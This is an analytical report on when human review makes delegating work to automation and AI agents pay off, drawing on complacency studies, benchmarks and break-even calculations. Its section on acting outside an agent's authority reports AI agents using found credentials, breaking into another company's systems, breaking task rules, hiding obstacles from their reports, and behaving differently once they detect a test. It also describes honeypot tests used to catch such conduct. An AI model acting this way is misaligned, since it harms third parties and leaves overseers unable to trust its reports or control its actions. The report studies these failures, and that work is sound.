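The Space Navigator players were probably good at noticing wrong routes because they were already redrawing so many others. People do much worse when their other work takes their eyes off the automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while software corrected engine malfunctions. They had to step in when the software missed one. Its reliability stayed constant at either 56 or 88 percent for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

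Participants caught about 82 percent of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it was constant. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants missed them because they were busy with other tasks and not looking.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give more attention to the manual ones and less to the automated one. If nothing seems to go wrong, they look at the automation even less. They then see few errors partly because they aren't looking. An obvious failure can interrupt this cycle. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not prevent it.

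Some errors are hard to notice even for people who are paying attention. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, Rodriguez (2023) had 104 people play an online chasing game, each working with two software agents to catch a fleeing target. One agent headed straight for the target and the other tried to cut it off. Rodriguez made the agents less reliable by adding random errors to the point they were heading for. The more reliable agents were off course about 10 percent of the time and the less reliable ones about 75 percent.

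Players trusted both kinds of agent about equally, and did about equally well with either when the game froze and they had to show where everyone had been. Teams with the less reliable agents caught the target more often, 3.87 times per round compared with 3.50, though the players' own catches hardly changed. Rodriguez suspects that random swerves made the chasing agent move more like the intercepting one, which had the better tactic.

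This experiment is poor evidence that less reliable teammates are better, because "reliability" meant sticking to a plan that was not the best. The significance test also treats 2,080 rounds as independent, although they came from only 104 people. The experiment is more informative about whether people notice when an agent departs from its plan. An agent can do so most of the time without its partners trusting it less, provided the results look all right.

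### Why people may catch fewer errors by better automation

If people check reliable automation less, they may catch a smaller share of its errors as it improves. The engine software experiment shows the effect of consistency more clearly than that of high reliability, but in the battlefield experiment the more reliable software's mistakes did more harm.

Suppose the freight yard dispatcher catches 80 percent of bad routes when the agent is 90 percent reliable, but only 30 percent when it is 99 percent reliable.

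| Per 1,000 routes | 90 percent reliable | 99 percent reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad routes | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 80 | 3 |
| Missed | 20 | 7 |
| Average loss per bad route | 22 minutes | 64.5 minutes |

She misses a much larger share of the bad routes but fewer of them in total. Because there are now a tenth as many bad routes, she would miss more in total only if the share she misses grew more than tenfold, which is possible only if she missed less than 10 percent before. For instance, if that share rose from 5 percent to 60 percent, she would miss six of 10 bad routes instead of five of 100.

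Complacency means checking less than the frequency and seriousness of errors warrant, so a person can catch fewer errors without being complacent. Suppose a one-minute check always reveals a bad route, and catching one saves 85 minutes. Checking every route is then worthwhile only if more than one in 85 is bad. With the 90 percent reliable agent, the dispatcher should check them all, which takes 1,000 minutes per 1,000 routes, plus 500 to fix the 100 bad ones. With the 99 percent reliable agent, she should check none and accept losing 900 minutes to the ten bad routes. She then catches no errors, but loses 600 fewer minutes in total than with the less reliable agent.

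This calculation changes if the errors hurt someone else. A dispatcher who skips a check to save time may be risking a driver's life, in which case checking would be worthwhile even if bad routes were very rare.

Schuler and Yang observed in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* that people checked less as they got used to an aid. In their experiment, 41 students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for people in photographs from a simulated drone. Participants could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs meant leaving the joystick task. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" and was right in 80 of the 100 trials, but the experimenters didn't tell participants how reliable it was.

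In the first 25 trials, participants reported a threat without looking at the photographs after 29 percent of the aid's alarms. In the last 25, they did so after 54 percent. The share of "safe" messages they accepted unchecked rose from 44 to 65 percent. Their scores for finding threats hardly changed, while their joystick scores rose from 156 to 202 out of 250. Practice with the joystick may explain part of that improvement, but checking less did not seem to hurt their performance much.

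The averages hide large differences between students. By the end, 16 of the 41 acted on more than nine in ten alarms without checking them, while 15 did so for fewer than one in ten. A system designed for the average rate of checking may therefore suit few of its users.

### Working out what has gone wrong

After noticing a bad route, the dispatcher has to decide whether it was a single mistake or a sign that the agent has got worse. If it was a single mistake, she can fix the route and carry on, but if the agent has got worse, she should watch it more closely or stop using it.

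Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment on how far reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches using an aid that was initially 75 or 90 percent reliable. After they had got used to the aid, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked the aid's answers over 100 trials and pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

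When reliability fell from 90 to 80 percent, doubling the number of errors, a typical participant needed nearly 40 trials to have a 50 percent chance of reporting the drop. After all 100 trials, the drop needed for a 50 percent chance was 4.6 points when reliability started at 90 percent and 2.5 points when it started at 75 percent.

People therefore seem less alert to a decline in a better aid. But the curves that Tan and colleagues fitted also show how likely a typical participant was to report a decline that had not happened.

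| Drop in reliability | Chance of reporting it within 100 trials, from 75 percent | From 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Participants with the better aid were slower to complain but somewhat more accurate at telling a real decline from bad luck. One likely reason for the greater accuracy is that a drop of five percentage points increases the number of errors by half if the aid starts at 90 percent, but by only a fifth if it starts at 75 percent.

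Real users would probably take longer to notice a decline, because these participants knew that one was possible and had been told to look for it. A dispatcher may also never check most of an autonomous teammate's work. Declines are even harder to detect when reliability is very high. If an agent slips from 99 to 98 percent, its error rate doubles, but the dispatcher would see, on average, two bad routes in 100 instead of one, and could conclude almost nothing from that difference.

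People also have trouble deciding who is wrong when they disagree with a machine. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents, some built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For one type of question, each human team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 82 percent of the time.

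Teams did much worse when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to switch to the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. The confidence scores were little help, since teams that relied on them to choose an answer were right only 52 percent of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more by making teams more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

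### Repairing an error in time

For the other type of question, the agents in the quiz could press a buzzer and answer without permission. If a team member answered wrongly before the end of the question, the whole team lost five points and its chance to answer. Nobody could take back an agent's answer, so the players' only remedy was to mute the agent for the rest of the game, which would also stop it from giving right answers.

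Gor and colleagues compared when players muted an agent with the best time to do so, calculated in hindsight. Players muted at the best moment in 9 percent of cases, too late in 73 percent and too early in 18 percent. But players need to see some mistakes before they have a reason to mute an agent, so many of the late decisions may have been sensible. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout.

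Gor and colleagues also report that players muted agents 3.4 questions too early on average, but one of the timing figures must be wrong. The early decisions came 9.8 questions too soon and made up only 18 percent of the total, so the average could be at most 1.8 questions early.

In the tournament, players' options for repairing an agent's errors depended on its role. Players could reject one bad answer from an advising agent and still use the next good one. When an agent acted alone, they could not undo its errors, and could prevent future ones only by giving up its future successes. This drawback would be smaller or absent if people could undo an autonomous teammate's actions.

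### Teams with a synthetic pilot

A team can't mute an agent it can't work without. Cooke, McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied this situation in a series of experiments, three of which they summarise in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). Teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft, and a photographer adjusted the camera and told the others whether each picture was good. They communicated only by text chat.

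One of the experiments compared teams whose pilot was a student with no special training, a trained member of the research staff, or a software agent that ran on a computer model of human thinking. Lyons and colleagues report that teams with the software pilot performed as well as teams made up entirely of novices, and both did worse than teams with the trained staff member. However, teams with the software pilot volunteered less information, which matters because good teammates anticipate what others need and tell them before they ask.

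The experimenters also set up unexpected problems, called roadblocks. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that teams with the expert pilot overcame more of these than teams with the software pilot, which did about as well as the novices. When conditions changed, the teams with the software pilot made fewer changes to how they communicated, used their controls and flew the aircraft. The novice teams made more changes to how they used their controls and flew, but they didn't overcome more roadblocks.

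Novice humans did no better, so the shortfall seems to have come from the synthetic pilot's lack of skill at teamwork, not simply from its being a machine. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that a pilot, human or software, could change how the other two teammates communicated over time, and that passive behaviour in the teams with a synthetic pilot led to rigid coordination. A reliability score for the pilot's flying would not measure this effect, which could make the whole team slower to deal with trouble.

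In later experiments, the researchers made the pilot and the equipment fail on purpose. A trained experimenter played the software pilot and imitated its limited vocabulary, which made it possible to stage the pilot's failures. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two such experiments in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*. They recorded 39 features of the team's messages, controls and aircraft every second, and measured how long the pattern took to change and settle after a failure.

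Teams changed their patterns more during failures than during routine flight. In both experiments, the timing of these changes correlated with how efficiently teams photographed their targets. It correlated less consistently with whether they got the photograph that the failure had put at risk. Adapting quickly may help teams recover, but the correlation could also arise because better teams both adapt faster and recover better.

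Recovery is also hard to score. One of Grimm and colleagues' measures is a team's efficiency on the target after a failure minus its efficiency on the target during the failure. A team that goes from 300 points during the failure to 800 on the next target scores 500. A team that stays at 800 throughout and one that stays at 300 both score zero, so an evaluator needs to know how far performance fell as well as how much it recovered.

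These experiments didn't vary the pilot's reliability over a range, so they don't provide a break-even point. But they suggest that the same failure could hurt one team much more than another.

### Trust and the decision to delegate

People who trust automation less after seeing it fail don't always use it less. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US Army aviators who did four simulated cockpit tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with automation that was 90 percent reliable.

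The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable. Their stated trust in it did not predict how much they used it either. Their use depended on the task. Without a prompt, they delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher.

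Reliability may still affect delegation. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and five minutes is not long to learn how reliable something is. Ranes and colleagues also lowered reliability by making the automation respond more slowly and less precisely, which may be harder to notice than an obvious mistake. Still, delegating the most demanding tasks could make sense even if the automation did them imperfectly. Aviators scored higher when they used automation more, but they chose when to use it, so it may not have caused the whole difference.

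In tests of a teammate, a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording what people delegate and check. The aviators' answers did not predict their behaviour, and Rodriguez's players gave similar ratings to agents that behaved very differently.

### What the word "teammate" changes

Critics of the word "teammate" fear that it raises people's expectations of a machine. The best way to test this would be to give two groups the same machine with the same errors and change only what the experimenters call it.

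The first of the synthetic-pilot experiments involved 20 teams of three students. A student flew the aircraft in every team, but in half of them the navigator and photographer couldn't see the pilot and believed it was a software agent. These teams were more passive and coordinated more rigidly than the others.

The belief may not explain all of that difference. In the ordinary teams, all three students saw one another and signed their consent forms together, but in the other teams the pilot was out of sight throughout. People may communicate more freely with someone they have met, whatever they believe about that person.

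Both groups in the experiment worked with a pilot who held a full place on the team, and differed in whether they thought the pilot was a person or a machine, so the experiment also doesn't compare a teammate with a tool. Those who believed it was a machine were more passive, which may mean they expected less of it. This doesn't support the idea that a machine needs to be more reliable because people call it a teammate. Even if the word "teammate" does raise expectations, the aviators' behaviour suggests that people's stated attitudes to automation may have little to do with how much work they hand over to it.

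## AI agents on long tasks: success, review and rework

People now hand whole tasks to AI agents, programs built on language models that work in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A programmer might ask an agent to add a feature to an app and look at the result two hours later. Like an autonomous teammate, the agent decides and acts without step-by-step supervision, but the programmer can still reject its work before anyone uses it. How reliable the agent must be depends largely on how much effort that review takes and how many failures it catches.

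### How errors add up over many steps

If a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all ten right about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To complete 90 percent of such tasks, it would need about 99 percent reliability per step. For a task of 100 steps, it would need about 99.9 percent.

Agents often repair their own mistakes, and without this they would rarely complete long tasks. For example, an agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and fix the line. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of steps right the first time and repairs four out of five mistakes before they affect the next step. Its effective reliability is then 99 percent per step, and it completes 90 percent of ten-step tasks. Without repairs, it would complete 60 percent, and halving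 its original error rate would raise that only to 78 percent.

Self-correction helps only with mistakes that the agent can detect and undo. If the agent misunderstands the programmer's request, it will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its faulty code will pass them. It also can't take back a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no other copy. If one of the ten steps is irreversible and its success rate stays at 95 percent, the overall success rate falls from 90 to 87 percent, and a mistake at that step may do much more damage than one the agent can fix.

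### When delegating with review pays

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task, v the time they need to review the agent's output, and r the agent's reliability. The reviewer catches a share d of failures and redoes those tasks from scratch. Each failure that slips through costs L, measured in the same units. Delegating then costs less on average than doing the work by hand if

v + (1 − r)(dH + (1 − d)L) < H

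Solving for r gives the break-even reliability, a special case of the general formula for automation that acts:

r* = 1 − (H − v) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

If the reviewer catches every failure, this simplifies to v/H, the review time divided by the time a person would take to do the work. A task that takes a person 120 minutes and can be reviewed in 30 is worth delegating to an agent that succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. If the reviewer catches only 70 percent of failures and each missed failure leads to 1,000 minutes of lost time, the threshold rises to about 77 percent. The table gives the break-even reliability for other cases with the same task and review time.

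| Share of failures caught | Missed failure costs 200 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90 percent | 30% | 57% | 85% |
| 70 percent | 38% | 77% | 94% |
| 50 percent | 44% | 84% | 96% |

An agent that works alone for hours can be helpful with reliability far below the 70 percent often quoted for decision aids, or it can need more than the 90 percent quoted for teammates. The difference comes mostly from the reviewer, and people tend to check automation less once it seems dependable.

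Reviewers can also reject good work. If they wrongly redo one good output in ten, the thresholds of 25 and 77 percent rise only to 28 and 79. Whether they have to start again after a failure matters more. If a reviewer catches every failure and can repair each one in 40 minutes, review and repair take 70 minutes, so even an agent that never gets the task quite right saves 50 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar estimate in *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on producing documents and files that professionals deliver at work. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, so with perfect review a model saves time if it succeeds on more than 27 percent of tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 39 percent, and reviewing all its work and redoing the failures would take about 355 minutes per task. GPT-4o, an older model with a success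 rate of about 12 percent, would have made the experts slower. Newer models have since replaced both. The estimate also assumes that experts catch every failure. If they missed one in five, and each miss led to 1,000 minutes of lost time, the threshold would rise to 44 percent and GPT-5 would fall short.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals first do most of them to show how long each takes a person. METR then runs each agent on the tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate, and its 80 percent horizon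 is defined the same way. Both horizons measure task difficulty by the time a person needs, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

The break-even reliability determines which horizon matters. Someone whose review catches every failure needs only 25 percent reliability, so they could delegate tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon. Someone who needs 77 percent reliability should stay close to the 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter.

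The 80 percent horizon had reached about four hours by early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to a chart that author and investor Ramez Naam discusses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. When METR added that model to its own chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had enlarged its task set in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer.

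On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, and most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, since few people have spent a week or more on each one.

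Even if the figures are right, a week-long horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave an agent alone for a week's worth of work. Suppose the agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its horizon would then be

- at 80 percent reliability: 13 hours
- at 95 percent: 3 hours
- at 99 percent: 35 minutes

Real agents don't fail at such a steady rate, so this is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 percent.

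Repeated doublings of an agent's time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

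The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. Someone who knows the project has less to gain from delegating. Suppose a job takes a newcomer 120 minutes but takes the person who wrote the code 40, and reviewing the agent's work takes either of them 30. Even if both catch every failure, delegating saves the newcomer time on average when the agent succeeds more than 25 percent of the time, while the code's author needs a success rate above 75 percent.

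### Repeating the same task

A 50 percent success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. METR found that GPT-5 was between these extremes on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

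This affects whether it is worth asking an agent to try again. Suppose a 30-minute review caught every failure on the 120-minute task, and the agent had an even chance of success on every attempt. A person who did the task by hand after one failed attempt would spend an average of 90 minutes. Allowing a second attempt first would reduce the average to 75 minutes.

Now suppose the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on a third, and has an even chance on the rest. A single attempt still takes 90 minutes on average, but allowing a second one raises the average to 95. Some second attempts succeed, but they save less time than the person loses reviewing second attempts at tasks the agent can't do.

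Patwardhan and colleagues also considered having a model try repeatedly until its work was good enough. With a 39 percent success rate and a 109-minute review, this would take about 280 minutes per task on average, less than if the person did the work by hand after the first failure. But this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model can't do some tasks at all, the person could keep reviewing failures indefinitely.

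If an agent consistently fails on the same kinds of task, people can learn to avoid giving it those tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time overall would be useless to someone who needs 77 percent reliability, unless that person can recognise the third of tasks that the agent always gets right. Someone who has worked with the agent for months may well be able to do this, but random failures would be much harder to predict.

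### Success rates on real work

METR designed its original tasks so that software could score them. Real work is messier, and the best public data on it come from AI companies studying their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify the outcomes and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work had needed at least one human intervention. These figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they could make the agents look better or worse than they were.

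According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and OpenAI cautioned that this may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

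Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35 percent that involved launching them and 25 percent that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. For the invented 120-minute task, an agent with a 79 percent success rate would be just worth using even if the reviewer missed 30 percent of failures, while an agent with a 25 percent rate would break even only if the reviewer caught every failure.

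Naam used the companies' data to estimate an 80 percent time horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The exact multiples are uncertain because the adjustment is Naam's own and the companies' methods differ, but Faisal reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

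An agent with a low rate of unassisted success can still be useful, because a brief intervention takes far less time than doing the whole task. Suppose a six-hour task takes an hour to review, and the reviewer catches every failure. The agent succeeds alone 35 percent of the time, succeeds after 20 minutes of steering another 35 percent, and fails the other 30 percent, leaving the person to do the task. Delegating then takes the person an average of 175 minutes instead of 360. Treating every steered task as a failure that someone had to redo would put the average at 294 minutes and miss most of the saving.

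Newer benchmarks are also designed to resemble real work. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and gives agents up to eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks in November, and that every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis intends GDPx to replace GDPval, in which models produce a document in a single attempt. The firm attributes some of the low scores to safety filters that stopped models from doing parts of the work. Assuming the reviewer catches every failure and none of the failed work can be reused, delegation at a 12 percent success rate saves time only if reviewing a task takes less than 12 percent as long as doing it.

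Review is probably also least effective where agents are weakest, on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's November update included tasks of this kind, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Software can test a program in seconds, but an expert may need hours to decide whether an evaluation measures the right thing, and could still be wrong.

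### Review as a bottleneck

One person can start many agents but has limited time to review their work. Infobae reports that in October, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more agents at once at peak times. Suppose each task takes 120 minutes to do by hand and 30 minutes to review. Suppose also that agents succeed 46 percent of the time, which is OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours. If reviewers catch every failure and redo the task by hand, they spend an average of 95 minutes per task. In an eight-hour day, a person could finish about five tasks this way instead of four, however many agents were running. At 79 percent reliability, they could finish nearly nine.

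When finished work piles up, people may be tempted to review it faster. Suppose the agents are 79 percent reliable and each missed failure wastes 1,000 minutes. With a 30-minute review that catches 90 percent of failures, a task takes 74 minutes on average, including the time lost to missed failures. With a 10-minute review that catches half of them, it takes 128 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand. But the reviewer spends only 23 minutes per task with the quick review, compared with 53 with the careful one. Other people may lose the remaining time weeks later, so the quick reviewer will look much more productive. OpenAI's experience suggests that this danger is real. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

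People can misjudge how long their own work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, describes a randomised trial in which sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is weak evidence about current agents. Developers are more likely to keep misjudging their time, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys to estimate how much time delegation saves.

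### Acting outside the agent's authority

A success rate measures how often an agent achieves its goal, including when it does something without permission to get there. Suppose an agent has to update a customer database but lacks access to one table. It finds a colleague's password in an old file, logs in and finishes the update. The update is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the database would approve it, and an evaluator would record a success. A more capable agent might do this more often because it would be better at finding ways around obstacles.

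A capable model can be kept from release because of how it behaves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had acted without users' permission and had failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that it had not met the company's standards for staying within scope, obtaining authorisation and reporting its actions. An evaluator who looked only at how many tasks the model completed could miss all these faults.

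The break-even calculation therefore needs another term. If the agent oversteps its authority in a share s of tasks and each breach costs X on average, delegation pays when

v + (1 − r)(dH + (1 − d)L) + sX < H

If an agent is 95 percent reliable on the two-hour task, a 30-minute review catches 90 percent of its failures, and each missed failure loses 1,000 minutes, the agent saves about 80 minutes per task without breaches. A breach in one task out of 100 would cancel this saving if each breach lost about 133 hours of work. At one breach per 1,000 tasks, each would have to lose about 1,330 hours.

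Losses on that scale are realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The break-in also harmed Hugging Face, so a company that counted only its own losses would underestimate X.

Breaches may also be common. Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx's alignment tests. The count doesn't distinguish trivial violations from dangerous ones, so it doesn't measure the likely harm. An agent that breaks a rule in almost every trial needs a separate assessment of which rules it breaks.

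OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, separately from its assessment of the model's capabilities. These include whether the model respects warnings and whether, while working on a difficult problem, it leaves alone a honeypot, a deliberately planted opportunity to misbehave.

A reviewer who wants to catch breaches has to check what the agent did as well as what it produced, and often starts with the agent's own account, which may be incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". Both models omitted obstacles from their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and OpenAI is investigating why. A reviewer who doesn't know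 about an obstacle has less reason to ask how the agent got past it. Reviewers would then have to spend longer on each task or miss more failures, and either would raise the break-even reliability.

Low breach rates in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and a model that can tell a test from real work may keep to its limits only during tests.

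## Designing the role to fit the reliability

If a system isn't reliable enough for its intended job, the designer can improve the system or change the job. Changing the job can mean letting the system make fewer decisions, making its errors easier to see or reverse, or limiting the damage they do.

| Design choice | What it changes | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only on confident cases | How often the system's errors take effect | A person has to handle the rest |
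| Preview before acting | Whether a person sees an error before it does harm | Time on every case |
| Undo | Whether a person can reverse an error | Useless if nobody notices in time |
| Limits on authority | How much the worst errors cost | Slower or less useful work |
| Stricter or looser alarms | The mix of false alarms and misses | Fewer of one means more of the other |
| Showing confidence, reasons or context | How easily a person can spot an error | Effort to read and weigh it |
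| Person judges before seeing the machine's answer | How independent the second look is | Saves no labour |
| Changing the level during the work | How much the system does at busy times | People must keep track of who does what |

### Acting only on confident cases

A system with selective autonomy acts alone when its confidence is high enough and leaves the rest to a person. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on calibrated decision models, defines two measures of how well this works. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

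Suppose the freight yard's routing agent is right 80 percent of the time. It reports high confidence in 60 percent of its routes and gets 95 percent of those right, so it is right on only 57.5 percent of the rest. A good route saves 10 minutes and a bad one wastes 90. The dispatcher doesn't watch the agent, so it must be right 90 percent of the time to break even. For every 100 routes, acting on all of them loses 1,000 minutes, while acting only on the 60 high-confidence routes saves 300.

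The agent could still suggest routes for the other 40 trucks, but its suggestions may be too inaccurate to be worth showing. If the dispatcher would get 80 percent of those routes right on her own, and picks at random between her route and the agent's whenever they differ, the suggestions reduce her accuracy to about 69 percent.

The threshold should apply to each case, not to the average. If the agent also acts on ten more routes, where it is right 70 percent of the time, it is still right on 91 percent of all the routes it handles, which is above break-even. But the ten extra routes lose 200 minutes, which cancels two-thirds of the saving.

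*GLiDE* also distinguishes deferral from abstention. With deferral, the operator sets the confidence threshold and can change it later. With abstention, the model has learned when to answer "I don't know", and its threshold may not suit the job. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer about half the time when its confidence was 77 percent. It would therefore answer many questions that an operator who needs 90 percent confidence would want it to decline.

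Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how much human review selective autonomy requires. They had 16 AI agents audit 750 cases from patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its verdict. They used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, and the other half to test whether the agent and its reviewers would together be right at least 76 percent of the time.

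Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5 and 72.8 percent. But people would have to review fewer of Sonnet 5's verdicts (29.6 percent) than GPT-5.4's (39.2 percent), because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five different confidence values, and the only policy that met the target sent every case to a person.

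Nobody reviewed these verdicts. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent right, although reviewers would receive the cases the agents were least confident about. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the target if reviewers got only 68 percent right, but GPT-5.4's would need them to get just over 80 percent right. The target was also modest. No agent was right more than 84 percent of the time on the half of cases where it was most confident, so none could have acted alone on half the cases in a job that needs 90 percent accuracy.

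### When confidence is misleading

Selective autonomy depends on calibrated confidence, meaning that a system is right in about 90 percent of the cases where it is 90 percent confident. If the routing agent were right on only 80 percent of its 60 confident routes, acting on them would lose 600 minutes instead of saving 300.

AI agents often overstate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to judge whether finished code changes had solved 100 software problems. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance that a change had worked at 73 percent on average, but only 35 percent had. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites early findings that agents may overestimate themselves simply because they have tools such as web search.

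If an agent is consistently overconfident, a developer can correct its confidence scores by comparing past scores with past results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because scores that are too high can still rank cases usefully. But correction doesn't help if successes and failures get similar scores. Given one successful code change and one failed one, GPT-5.2-Codex scored the successful one higher only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

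Kaddour and colleagues also told agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the estimates but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad changes, so they were no more useful for deciding which changes a person should review.

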